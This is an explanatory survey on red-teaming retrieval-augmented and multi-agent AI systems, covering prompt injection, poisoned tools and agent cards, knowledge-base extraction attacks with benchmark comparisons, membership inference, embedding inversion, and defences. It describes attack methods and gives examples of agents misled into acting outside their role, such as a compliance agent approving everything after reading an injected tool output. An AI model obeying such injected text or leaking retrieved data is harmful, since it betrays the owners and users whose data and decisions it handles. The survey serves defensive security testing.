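# Red-teaming multi-agent and retrieval-augmented AI systems for prompt injection and data leakage

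## The systems, the attacks and the exercise

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to learn how it fails before a hostile attacker does. The practice comes from military exercises, and security staff have long used it on computer networks. With language models, it at first mostly meant trying to get a chatbot to write something it should not. Companies now build systems in which the model answers from internal documents, reads incoming email, queries databases, sends messages and hands parts of its work to other models. These abilities give an attacker far more opportunities.

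Two kinds of failure matter most here. In prompt injection, text from an attacker changes what the model does. In data leakage, information reaches someone who has no right to it. Injection often leads to leakage, but either can happen without the other.

### One question through a document store

A language model's training data ends at some date and doesn't include a firm's internal files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by fetching passages from a document store, called the knowledge base, and giving them to the model with the question. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation.

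Indexing happens before users ask any questions. Suppose a company loads its contracts, its staff handbook and some years of email. Software cleans the files and cuts them into chunks, short passages that the system stores and fetches as units. An embedding model, which is a neural network, turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The vectors go into a database built to find the ones closest to a given vector.

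When an employee asks how much notice a certain supplier must give, the embedding model turns the question into a vector. The database returns the *k* chunks whose vectors are nearest to it, where *k* is set by the developer. The system puts those chunks into a prompt with the developer's fixed instructions and the question, and the language model uses that prompt to write its answer.

Many RAG systems add stages to basic retrieval and generation. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how RAG systems leak data, describes a longer pipeline. A rewriter turns the question *Q* into several variants to widen the search, and the retriever fetches candidate chunks for all of them. A reranker, a second model that compares each candidate with the question more closely, sorts the chunks, and a summariser condenses what is left into a final context *C*. The language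 model then answers from [*C*; *Q*], the context followed by the question.

The similarity search ranks chunks by meaning. Unless the developer adds a check, it ignores who wrote a chunk and who may read it. An attacker who can add a document to the store therefore has to make it resemble the questions people will ask and still rank high after reranking. An attacker who can only ask questions has to word them to retrieve chunks from as much of the store as possible.

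### One request through several agents

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine or an email account, and take several steps to complete a task. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or delegate work to each other. They often work under an orchestrator, an agent that splits a request into parts and assigns them to specialist agents.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of this kind to attack. An orchestrator directs five specialist agents that analyse financial documents, and it collects their results along the way. The retrieval agent fetches company filings, the code agent runs calculations, the analysis agent works through database records, the compliance agent checks the result against regulatory limits, and the output agent delivers it.

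Paul and Nandy also describe how such a chain goes wrong. The compliance agent calls a tool, and the tool's response contains an instruction to approve everything. The agent takes this into its reasoning and reports an approval. The orchestrator trusts the report and routes it onwards, and no later step checks it. They hold that this cannot happen in a single-model system, which is half right. The malicious text enters through a tool's output, just as it would with one agent, but in a multi-agent system the next agent receives the approval the attacker wanted as another agent's finding.

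Two protocols now standardise much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the link between an AI application and outside data or tools. The application, or host, contains clients, which connect to servers that offer resources (data to read), prompts (ready-made templates) and tools (functions the model can run). Under the specification, developers must get the user's consent before the application invokes any tool, and should treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. MCP's maintainers acknowledge in the specification that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, so whoever builds the application has to. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, though downloads are a poor guide to how many systems are running.

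The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers the handing of work from one agent to another. In the example from Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, a hiring manager asks an agent to find candidates for a job listing, and it brings in other agents to help. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, boils the protocol down to four objects:

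- an agent card, a file that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in;
- a task, the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as working or completed;
- a message, made of text, files or structured data;
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produces.

The calling agent sees only the other agent's card and the task's progress, not its tools, memory, model or plan. This makes testing harder because, if an outside agent returns a poisoned result, the log on the calling side shows the result but not how it was produced.

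The card itself can carry injected instructions in a description or example, because it arrives over the network and goes into a model's context, the text the model works from when it produces its output. Ghumare (2026) points this out in the second part of the guide and advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, sets exact rules for signing cards. A valid signature proves that nobody altered the card after signing, but not that the signer is trustworthy.

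### Why injection works

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text, and predicts the next one. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, the retrieved chunks and the results of earlier tool calls. Developers can label the untrusted parts, but the labels are also tokens. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that models are vulnerable because they follow instructions in text, which is also what makes them useful, and cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are following.

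He named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the site's database runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that it never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that the shared name is misleading because a language model has no separate channel for data. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that the model is "inherently confusable" and that injection may never have a complete fix.

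Developers can train models to rank instructions above anything in the data, mark the data sections, or run a detector over incoming text, and David C grants that these partial remedies help. How much a lower chance of success helps depends on how often the attacker can try. Willison remarks that vendors like to advertise that their protective filters catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. If 5% of attempts got through and each were independent, 50 attempts would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts are not independent. The attacker's chance is higher if they learn from each refusal and lower if the security team notices them after a few tries.

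Researchers distinguish between direct and indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the user types instructions that override what the developer intended. Perez and Ribeiro described it in 2022, and *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites them among the early evidence that typed text can override a hidden developer prompt. In indirect injection, which Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, the attacker needs no access to the system. They hide instructions in an email, a web page or a database field and wait for the system to read it on someone else's behalf. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. An applicant adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The model follows the instruction, and the recruiter, who is the only user, sees nothing odd.

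Writers disagree about what counts as prompt injection. Willison reserves the term for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and uses "jailbreaking" for cases where users persuade a model to break its own rules. He objects that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as a problem of chatbots embarrassing their makers. Paul and Nandy, like Jing and colleagues, also count direct attacks by users as injection. The wider definition makes sense for a RAG system over private files, because a user who types instructions may be trying to get someone else's documents.

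### Who can write, who can read, and where data can go

Whether an injection does any harm depends on the system around the model. The first thing to establish is who can put text where the system will read it, which is usually more people than the owner expects. Anyone can email the company, file a bug report on a public project or publish a web page, and a supplier's database may feed directly into a tool the agent calls. The second is what the system can read, which for a personal assistant is usually everything its user can read.

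Exits, the ways data can leave a system, are the hardest to count. Email is an obvious exit for an agent that can send it, but Willison notes that any web request can also carry data out, including one made when an image loads or the user clicks a link. The web address can contain the stolen text, and the attacker's server records every address requested from it.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination in one agent of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick such an agent into fetching private data and sending it out, as in EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Willison also cites an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that combined all three in a single tool. It could read private code and public bug reports, which an attacker can write, and it could publish proposed changes. Most vendors who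 fixed flaws of this type did so by blocking the route through which data could leave. A red team that checks only whether data got out will then record a pass, even though the model may still follow the injected instruction.

The trifecta describes data theft by an outsider. It leaves out many other harms, such as a false approval from a compliance agent. The "Agents Rule of Two" has a wider third element. As summarised in an SC Media article by a practitioner at the security firm Sophos, it holds that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change anything in the outside world. The same article acknowledges that the work people want from agents tends to need all three. The trifecta also does not fit a RAG chatbot with a hostile user, who needs no outside content or web request because the chatbot's answer displays the data.

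In a system with several agents, one may read the web, another may hold the customer records and a third may send email, so each looks safe when reviewed alone. A reviewer therefore has to count these capabilities across the whole chain. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An orchestrator that forwards a summary of a stranger's email to a privileged agent breaks this rule, even if nobody intended it to.

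### The scenarios that testers usually try

Bodea's thesis, *Privacy Issues and Privacy-preserving Mechanisms in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), which preceded the review of 72 papers, identifies five points where data can leak: the source dataset, the vector database, the retrieved chunks, the answer and users' prompts. In the later review, Bodea and colleagues add eight types of deliberate attack and complain that few papers state which form of leakage they protect against. Paul and Nandy list 14 routes into a multi-agent system. These lists, together with the attacks on agent cards that Ghumare describes, cover most of what a red team will want to try.

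| Scenario | Where the attacker's text enters | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction of the knowledge base | The attacker's own questions | Answers repeat stored chunks |
| Membership inference | The attacker's own questions | The attacker can tell whether a given record is in the store |
| Prompt extraction | The attacker's own questions | Another user's input comes out |
| Poisoned answer | A planted document with false content | Someone else's question gets the attacker's answer |
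| Indirect injection with exfiltration | A planted document, email or web page | Private data reaches a place that the attacker controls |
| Poisoned tool | A tool's description or its output | The agent picks the wrong tool or acts outside its role |
| Forged or poisoned agent card | The card that a calling agent fetches | Work goes to the attacker's agent, or the card's text steers the caller |
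| Agent-to-agent injection | The output of a compromised agent | A second agent acts on it and, with a self-spreading prompt, passes it on |
| Orchestrator manipulation | Any text that reaches the orchestrator | Work goes to the wrong agent, the combined result is false, or the job never ends |

Extraction, membership inference and prompt extraction need little more than an account. In the other scenarios the attacker may never log in.

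### How an exercise runs

The owner and the testers start by agreeing on a written scope. It states which agents, data stores and accounts the exercise covers, whether the data is real or a copy, and what the testers must not touch. Connections to other companies need particular care, because one company's permission does not cover an agent that another company runs.

The threat model comes next. It describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model for extraction, the attacker wants as many distinct chunks as possible within a fixed number of rounds, can only send questions and read answers, and does not know how the system is built but can guess its subject. Paul and Nandy's attacker controls some content that at least one agent processes, controls no agent, and wants an agent to do something outside its role. A system can hold up well against an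 attacker who only asks questions and fail badly against one who plants content, so a result means little unless the threat model is reported with it.

The testers then place the attack. For indirect injection, this means putting text where the system will read it, through an upload, an email or a stand-in for an outside tool. Pasting the hostile passage straight into the model's prompt is a shortcut that tests whether the model obeys the passage but not whether the retriever would have fetched it. Paul and Nandy prepared 50 variants for each of their 14 routes. Two security researchers wrote the first variants by hand, templates varied the names and formatting, and the team reworked variants that failed in early rounds.

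A single run of the attack is weak evidence because the same model can give different answers to the same input. Zhang and colleagues allow each attack 200 questions. Some of the attacks they test send questions prepared in advance, while others use each answer to shape the next question. An adaptive attacker goes further and changes the attack in response to the system's defences and answers. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their fixed set of variants may understate what such an attacker would achieve.

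The attack success rate is the number of attempts that meet the test's definition of success, divided by the total number of attempts. In Paul and Nandy's test, an attempt succeeds if it causes a "scope violation", meaning that the target agent does something outside its permitted role. Poisoned documents succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, a rate of 48%. Paul and Nandy's 67% figure is instead the share of agents, four out of six, against which at least one attack succeeded.

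Zhang and colleagues show how much the definition of a successful attack can matter. They count a question as a successful trigger if the answer reproduces more than half of any retrieved chunk, by a standard measure of words that recur in the same order. Other researchers had called the share of questions that succeed the attack success rate, but Zhang and colleagues renamed it because security people usually mean something else by that term. In their comparison, an attack called DGEA scored 100% on this rate against Google's Gemini 3 Flash with a store of scientific texts. It obtained 6.7% of the distinct chunks that a perfect attack could have collected with the same number of questions, because its questions kept fetching the same few passages. The first figure shows whether the model will repeat what it retrieves, while the second matters more to the owner of the database.

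Testers can easily check whether an exfiltration attack worked by planting a made-up record with a unique string and seeing whether the string reaches their server. Logs help them assess other attacks. David C recommends that operators record enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. A red team can use the same records to see at which step an attack succeeded or failed.

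After the owner changes something, the testers should run all the attacks again, because a defence against one kind may not affect another. In Paul and Nandy's retest, cryptographic signatures on the messages between agents cut the success rate of agent-to-agent injection from 31% to 2.8%, but injection through tool outputs stayed at 43%. Their paper is more useful as a pattern for an exercise than as a source of rates. The drop in agent-to-agent injection is a little puzzling, because an agent that has taken in a hostile instruction can still sign its own messages. With all four defences in place, they report that the overall rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the weighting that reproduces the 31.2% from their results by category gives about 3.2% for the defended system. They also took the highest rate among three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

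A retest should also include ordinary work. The filter that Paul and Nandy placed between agents wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. At that rate, the filter would interrupt about three in ten jobs in a workflow with 15 internal messages, assuming errors were independent.

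## Laboratory tests: extracting documents by asking questions

Anyone with an account on a RAG chatbot can try to copy its knowledge base by asking for it. The attacker sends a question with an instruction to repeat the retrieved text. The system fetches the chunks nearest to the question, and the attacker saves the model's answer and sends another question. After enough rounds, the attacker has either a large part of the knowledge base or many copies of the same few pages.

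Each message has a part for the retriever and a part for the model. Zhang and colleagues, who built the LeakDojo testing framework, write it as *A* ⊕ *I*, where *A* is an anchor query that determines what the system fetches and *I* is an instruction to copy out the fetched text. The anchor has to change every round because the same anchor fetches the same chunks, but the instruction can stay the same. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the instruction into the request to repeat the text and any wording that gets this request past a model trained or told to refuse it.

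The first attacks of this kind, published in 2024, used randomly sampled text as the anchor and simply asked the model to repeat its context. They are known in later papers as TGTB, from *The Good and the Bad* by Zeng and colleagues, and PIDE, from *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* by Zhenting Qi and colleagues. Neither attack uses the answers to plan the next question.

Four later attacks choose their queries in different ways. RAG-Thief, by Jiang and colleagues, has a language model continue a chunk that the attacker already holds, since the continuation may resemble a neighbouring passage. *Pirates of the RAG* (PoR), by Di Maio and colleagues, explores the store through keywords. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's DGEA picks a point in the vector space far from everything extracted so far and swaps tokens in the query until the query's vector is near that point, which tends to produce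 nonsense text. IKEA, which Yuhao Wang and colleagues published in 2025, drops the instruction to copy text. It uses questions that a curious user might ask and favours topics that have produced answers over those that haven't.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

The papers behind these attacks used different stores, models and numbers of queries, so their published results could not be used to rank the attacks. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the six attacks 200 queries. They ran them against six main models and four stores of English text: 3,633 medical documents (NFCorpus), 5,183 scientific documents (SciFact), 57,638 financial documents (FiQA) and 577,401 emails from the energy company Enron. They also ran all six attacks against eight more models, for a total of fourteen, but only on the medical store. Further tests used some of these eight models with other stores. Each document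 counted as one chunk. Each main result is an average over three systems: a basic one, one with a reranker, and one with a reranker and a rewriter. PIDE had no public set of queries, so Zhang and colleagues had a language model write some and called the result GEN-PIDE.

They use four measures. Let *N* be the number of queries and *k* the number of chunks that each query fetches.

- Adversarial Retrieval Coverage (ARC) is the number of distinct chunks fetched during the whole attack, divided by *k* × *N*.
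- Successful Leak Trigger (SLT) is the share of queries whose answer reproduces more than half of at least one fetched chunk.
- Chunk Cumulative Leakage (CCL) is the number of distinct chunks that the answers reproduced to that standard, divided by *k* × *N*.
- Chunk Recovery Rate (CRR) covers successful queries only. For each one, it takes the chunk that the answer copied best, counts the tokens in unbroken matching runs of at least 50, and divides by the chunk's length. The reported figure is the average.

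CCL comes closest to measuring what the attacker wants, but it is a share of what a perfect attack could collect in 200 queries, not of the whole store. With at most ten chunks per query, a perfect attack would collect 2,000 Enron emails, less than 0.4% of the total. Copying a whole store takes longer. In an extended run of PoR, apparently on the small medical store, coverage reached 30.4% after 500 queries, 62.7% after 2,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. Even basic monitoring of query volumes ought to reveal 6,000 queries from one account.

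CRR can also mislead because it excludes failed queries. TGTB had a CRR of 84.2% against Qwen3-235B and the Enron emails, even though only about one query in 200 had worked.

The CCL results for the Enron emails, in per cent, show how little one test can say about the next:

| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 72.3 | 69.5 | 20.7 | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
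| GEN-PIDE | 69.4 | 36.8 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 38.8 |
| DGEA | 11.2 | 16.5 | 13.3 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 8.1 |
| RAG-Thief | 44.4 | 3.3 | 28.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| PoR | 88.3 | 83.2 | 73.7 | 70.2 | 46.2 | 6.8 |
| IKEA | 23.2 | 15.4 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

PoR extracted 88.3% of the possible maximum with Gemini 3 Flash and 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3. A tester who tried only PoR would have called the DeepSeek system fairly safe, yet RAG-Thief extracted 64.4% from it. With GPT-5.1, the order reversed and PoR extracted more than RAG-Thief. PoR still found the emails in the DeepSeek system, but the model mostly didn't copy them out. Between Gemini and DeepSeek, PoR's coverage fell only from 88.4% to 75.4%, while its trigger rate fell from 100% to 12.0%.

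Results can vary even when the same attack is run on the same model. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, while testing PoR on the medical store. They describe the effect as small, but CCL ranged from 39.4% to 56.5%. A ten-point gap between two systems, each measured once, is therefore not enough to show that one is safer.

### Why some attacks keep fetching the same pages

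*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) counts total and distinct leaked chunks separately. In 250 queries to a store of medical conversations, using the now old Llama 2 7B, the TGTB attack extracted 650 chunks, of which 103 were distinct. PoR extracted 445 distinct chunks, and the paper's own attack, also called ALDEN, extracted 574. It estimates which topics the store contains and steers later questions towards those it has visited least. At three chunks per query, 250 queries can retrieve at most 750 chunks, but the paper reports a total of 1,039 for one attack, so its "chunk" can't always be the unit that the retriever fetches. The distinct counts are all below 750.

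In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DGEA had the worst coverage of the six attacks overall, between 5% and 17%. But Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026; Zhisheng Qi, not the Qi of PIDE), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, found it the best of their six, with an average of 60.9% on a similar measure. Their further experiments suggest that the embedding model explains the difference. DGEA tunes its queries to one embedding model, and its coverage dropped sharply when the target's retriever used a different one. CopyBreak (the later version of RAG-Thief) and IKEA write natural sentences, which all three embedding models in the test place roughly where the attacker intends. Few outsiders know which embedding model a company uses, so the lower figures seem closer to what a real attacker would get from DGEA.

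Qi and colleagues also found an easy way to improve existing attacks, which steer away from chunks they have already extracted but may still send near-identical questions. When each new question also had to differ from the earlier ones, average coverage rose for all six attacks. IKEA's rose from 24.5% to 35.5%.

### Coverage times trigger rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two parts of an attack contribute independently, so leakage (CCL) is approximately coverage (ARC) times the trigger rate (SLT). For TGTB against GPT-5.1 and the Enron emails, coverage was 87.0% and the trigger rate was 84.5%, which gives a predicted leakage of 73.5%. The measured leakage was 69.5%. For PoR against DeepSeek-V3 and the same emails, predicted leakage was 9.0% and measured leakage was 6.8%.

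Some of this agreement comes from the definitions. If every query leaks everything it fetches, SLT is 100% and CCL must equal ARC, whatever the attack. Many of the trigger rates are above 90%, so those cases provide little evidence about independence. The rule can overestimate CCL when an answer copies only some of the fetched chunks, because a query counts as a full success if the answer reproduces even one chunk, while CCL counts only the chunks reproduced. For IKEA against DeepSeek-V3 on the financial store, the rule predicts 61.1% × 71.8% = 43.9%, nearly twice the measured 22.9%.

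A better test is to swap the parts between attacks. Zhang and colleagues combined each attack's questions with each attack's copying instruction, making 36 combinations, and tested them against Qwen3-8B and the scientific store. TGTB's questions leaked 18.8% with their own instruction and 37.9% with RAG-Thief's. Switching to RAG-Thief's instruction also raised leakage from PoR's questions from 56.3% to 63.2%. DGEA's questions leaked less than 8% with every instruction, because the model can't copy chunks that the retriever never fetched. Changing the instruction hardly affected coverage for most attacks, but GEN-PIDE's coverage ranged from 18.5% to 48.1%. The retriever embeds the whole message, including the instruction, so the instruction may have skewed the search, although the generated questions could also have differed between runs.

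The rule is accurate enough to guide a red team. Testers can measure coverage and trigger rate separately, then pair the best questions with the best instruction. Running each published attack only in its published form would understate the risk, as TGTB's doubled result shows. The owner can also use the two numbers to decide where to work. If coverage is high but the trigger rate is low, the protection depends on the model usually not copying the text it retrieves, and that may change when the supplier updates the model.

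### Do better models leak more?

Zhang and colleagues report that models which follow instructions better also leak more. They compare the trigger rate with scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check. The correlation is 0.578 (p = 0.039), so differences in IFEval score account for about a third of the variation in trigger rate. The p-value matches a sample of 13 models, which is small enough that one or two models can shift the result considerably.

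The results also differ between individual attacks. On the medical store, TGTB's trigger rate fits the claim: it was 98.0% with Gemini 3 Flash, which has the highest IFEval score of the main models, and 1.7% with DeepSeek-V3, which has the lowest. RAG-Thief's rate contradicts it, at 34.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and 100% with DeepSeek-V3. Qi and colleagues, working with older models, found support for the claim. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied more than the small open models Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B when an attack included an instruction to copy. With IKEA, which includes no such instruction, the four models were about equal.

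A RAG system also contains instructions from its developer, and a model that follows instructions well may follow those rather than the attacker's. He et al. tested earlier attacks on 1,000 entries from a collection of medical conversations, with and without a system prompt that told the model not to disclose the stored text. With the prompt, the attacks extracted nothing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o mini, but they still extracted as much as 17.8% of the store from DeepSeek-V3, the one open model in the test. He et al. attribute this to weaker adherence to the developer's instructions. Following instructions well, which helps an attacker when a system has no defense, can therefore help the owner when the system prompt forbids disclosure. The correlation in LeakDojo describes systems whose developers had not given the model instructions that conflicted with the attacker's.

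The newest models in these tests, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, came out in late 2025. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for their successors, and the reversals above are a good reason not to assume it does.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that systems with more faithful answers leak more. An answer is faithful if the retrieved text supports it, and faithful answers are the main reason to use RAG. They had a language model judge faithfulness and found that it rose with CCL across models and system designs on three stores. They call this an inherent trade-off between privacy and utility.

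That claim overstates the link between leakage and faithfulness, much of which appears when a summariser is added. With Gemma 3 27B on the scientific store, the summariser reduced leakage from 20.2% to 0.9% and faithfulness from 86.4% to 41.4%. A model that receives mangled text can neither copy it nor answer from it properly, so both numbers fall. Without the summariser, the link is weaker. On the same store, the basic system with Qwen2.5 14B had a faithfulness of 91.0% and leaked 3.1%, while the one with Gemma had a faithfulness of 88.3% and leaked 13.8%.

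Zhang and colleagues' other measures of usefulness suggest no general trade-off between usefulness and preventing leaks. Greater relevance to the user's question was associated with less leakage, with a correlation of −0.65 on the financial store. They conclude that a system can be relevant and informative without reproducing its sources word for word. Answers can be grounded in documents without reciting them, though in these tests the simplest way to stop the recitation also made the answers less grounded.

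Other common improvements had smaller effects. Adding a reranker changed little. The rewriter raised coverage on the medical and financial stores by widening the search, but slightly lowered it on the scientific one. Where it helps, the wider search compensates for poorly worded questions, whether they come from an attacker or an ordinary user.

### What four defences stop, and what they cost

Qi and colleagues' benchmark, presented at the KDD data-mining conference in 2026, tests four defences against DGEA, CopyBreak, IKEA and three simpler attacks that use random anchors. The document stores contain medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon descriptions.

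The first defence sets a similarity threshold, so that the retriever discards chunks too far from the question even if nothing closer exists. This works against attacks whose queries resemble nothing in the store. DGEA's average coverage fell from 60.9% to 24.0%, but CopyBreak's fell only from 26.5% to 22.4%. IKEA's rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, which the formula for coverage can explain. Qi and colleagues divide the number of distinct chunks by the number of all chunks the retriever returned. A threshold reduces the second number, so the ratio can rise even when the attacker collects no more than before. Counting distinct chunks would have avoided this problem.

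Stricter thresholds protect documents better but make retrieval worse. Between similarity thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, coverage dropped almost to zero for nearly every attack. Recall, the share of relevant documents that the system finds for honest users, also fell heavily, though Qi and colleagues don't say by how much. Few owners would accept a threshold that removed about half of the relevant documents, yet even with one, SECRET, an attack developed by He and colleagues, extracted 24.6% of a store of 1,000 documents in about 100 queries.

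The second defence, a query block, uses a language model to reject questions that look like extraction attempts. It stopped most attacks in Qi and colleagues' tests but failed against IKEA, whose questions look harmless. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar detector that strips out the suspicious part of a question instead of rejecting the whole question. It cut GEN-PIDE's leakage from 57.5% to 0.2% on DeepSeek-V3 with the financial store. When they disguised the copying request as a routine task to perform on the documents, leakage rose back to 59.6% with the detector still running.

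An output filter reduced that to 26.5%. The filter blocks answers that overlap heavily with the retrieved text, but its overlap score drops when an answer also contains a lot of other text. Zhang and colleagues reject the same score as a measure of leakage for this reason. Llama Guard is a general safety filter designed to detect harmful content, which financial documents are not. It made almost no difference to the undisguised attack, with 56.8% leaked when it was used and 57.5% when it wasn't.

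Neither team reports how many legitimate questions its detector would block. It would surely block some, since a lawyer who asks for the exact wording of a clause is requesting verbatim text. The detector also adds a model call to every question.

The third defence is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal raw or private text. It is easy to add, and in Qi and colleagues' tests it weakened most attacks apart from IKEA. But it did very little against an attacker prepared to adapt. In tests by He and colleagues, the SECRET attack, which they tuned to get past refusals, extracted between 34.0% and 49.4% of the store from four models with such a prompt, compared with 36.5% to 49.1% without it. No one has measured how much the prompt hinders users who need a direct quotation.

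The fourth defence instructs the model to summarise the retrieved text and include only what the question requires. This reduced copying in every attack. Word overlap between DGEA's answers and the retrieved text fell from 99.0% to 12.9% on a Vietnamese medical store and from 53.4% to 20.8% on a Chinese one. If the anchor is unrelated to the chunks, there may be nothing to summarise and the answer comes back empty. Qi and colleagues don't measure how summarising affects ordinary answers. LeakDojo's results give some idea of the range, although its summariser runs as a separate step before the answer. With Gemma 3 27B on the financial store, it cut leakage from 39.2% to 8.5% and faithfulness from 89.6% to 78.5%, a much better trade-off than on the scientific store. With Kimi K2 on the medical store, leakage rose from 4.0% to 7.0% and faithfulness still fell.

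Qi and colleagues also tried SAGE, which rewrites the entire store in different words before anyone queries it. On the two smaller stores, it beat both summarising and the system prompt. They estimate that rewriting the Enron emails would take more than ten days and cost about $6,100. A company could afford that once, but it might not be able to rely on rewritten contracts.

### Getting the information without the text

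All of these defences are weakest against IKEA, which may also be the attack the benchmarks measure worst. Zhang and colleagues score verbatim copying, so they attached a copying instruction to IKEA's questions, which defeats the point of the attack. The IKEA row in the table above is therefore weak evidence of how the attack performs as its inventors intended. Qi and colleagues ran it without the instruction, and word overlap with the retrieved text was about 0.2% on the Chinese store and 2% on the Vietnamese one. An attacker can't pirate a book with so little verbatim text, but may still learn a patient's diagnosis from a paraphrase.

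When a RAG system paraphrases its documents, an attacker has to work out which parts of the answer came from the document store and which the model would have said anyway. In *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask the RAG system and an ordinary language model the same question, then compare the answers sentence by sentence. A second model checks for contradictions, since an embedding model can score "safe" and "unsafe" as similar. A classifier then picks out the sentences that probably came from private documents. Chen and colleagues report accuracy above 90% when the attacker knows the store's subject and 80% when the store mixes several subjects. The same method could help red teams find leaks that a search for copied text would miss.

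In membership inference, the attacker already has a document, or a good guess at one, and only wants to know whether the store contains it. The simplest method is to ask the system outright. Other methods hide words in the document and test how well the system fills them in, or compare the system's answers with the document's content. A publisher can use the attack to check whether a company has loaded its books without a licence. If the store belongs to a clinic for one disease, learning that a particular patient's letter is in it reveals the patient's condition. Chen and colleagues dismiss the whole approach as impractical because the attacker needs an exact copy. That requirement rules out discovering unknown documents, as He and colleagues also point out, but the publisher and clinic examples don't depend on discovering any.

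An attacker who obtains the vector database, for example through a stolen backup or a badly configured server, can try to turn the vectors back into text without asking the system any questions. John Morris and colleagues describe a way to do this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their method guesses a passage, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen vector and corrects the guess, repeating these steps many times. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, so vectors are not the unreadable scrambled text that companies sometimes take them for. Real chunks are usually longer and harder to recover in full, but 32 tokens are enough to hold a name and a diagnosis. Defences in the chatbot don't prevent this attack, so the owner has to protect the vector database as carefully as the documents themselves.

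### Shared indexes and document permissions

A chatbot that recites documents leaks nothing if every user may already open them. This objection applies to most of the figures above. Zhang and colleagues count every copied chunk as leakage, including chunks of published scientific text, and neither they nor Qi and colleagues give different users different access rights. Their percentages measure how much of a store an attacker can copy out, whether or not the attacker had a right to see it.

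The figures matter most when people with different access rights share one index. A company may index salary letters alongside the canteen menu, a supplier may store several customers' files together, or a public help desk may draw answers from a folder that also holds internal notes. Extraction can also matter when every user is allowed to read every document, because permission to read does not imply permission to copy the whole collection. The owner of a legal database, for example, would object if a subscriber copied all of it.

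Document-level permissions deal with the first kind of case. When the system indexes a document, it stores with each chunk a list of the people or groups who may read it. When a user asks a question, the retriever searches only the chunks that user may see. The model never receives the others, so no wording can make it repeat them. This applies David C's rule about privileges to retrieval. Unlike the four benchmarked defences, it doesn't depend on guessing the user's intent or on the model following its instructions.

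If the system fetches the ten nearest chunks and only then removes the forbidden ones, the user may get incomplete answers or none, and can sometimes infer from the gaps that restricted material exists. Filtering before or during the search avoids this.

Permissions protect documents only if the access lists are accurate. Many companies have folders that everyone can open but nobody has looked through, and a chatbot will search them. An employee who changes departments keeps the old access until someone updates the index. If a document mixes public and confidential passages, a single list for the whole document will either expose the confidential passages or block the public ones. Summaries, cached answers and saved conversations need their own lists because they can contain restricted text from the original documents.

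Permissions also don't stop subscribers from copying out a collection they are allowed to read. Preventing that requires limits on volume. For scale, the long PoR run took thousands of queries to extract most of a small store. On a public help desk, where every visitor has the same rights, the index is safe only if it contains nothing visitors shouldn't read.

The filter also checks the access rights of the person asking the question, so it protects the store only if that person is the attacker. A planted document can reach an employee with broad access, and an agent that searches under its own privileged account may fetch text that its user has no permission to open.

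## Laboratory tests: planting documents that a system will retrieve

An attacker who can add text to a knowledge base can plant a document and wait for the system to retrieve it in response to someone else's question, without querying the system themselves. Support tickets, shared wikis and uploaded files can all let outsiders add text to an index.

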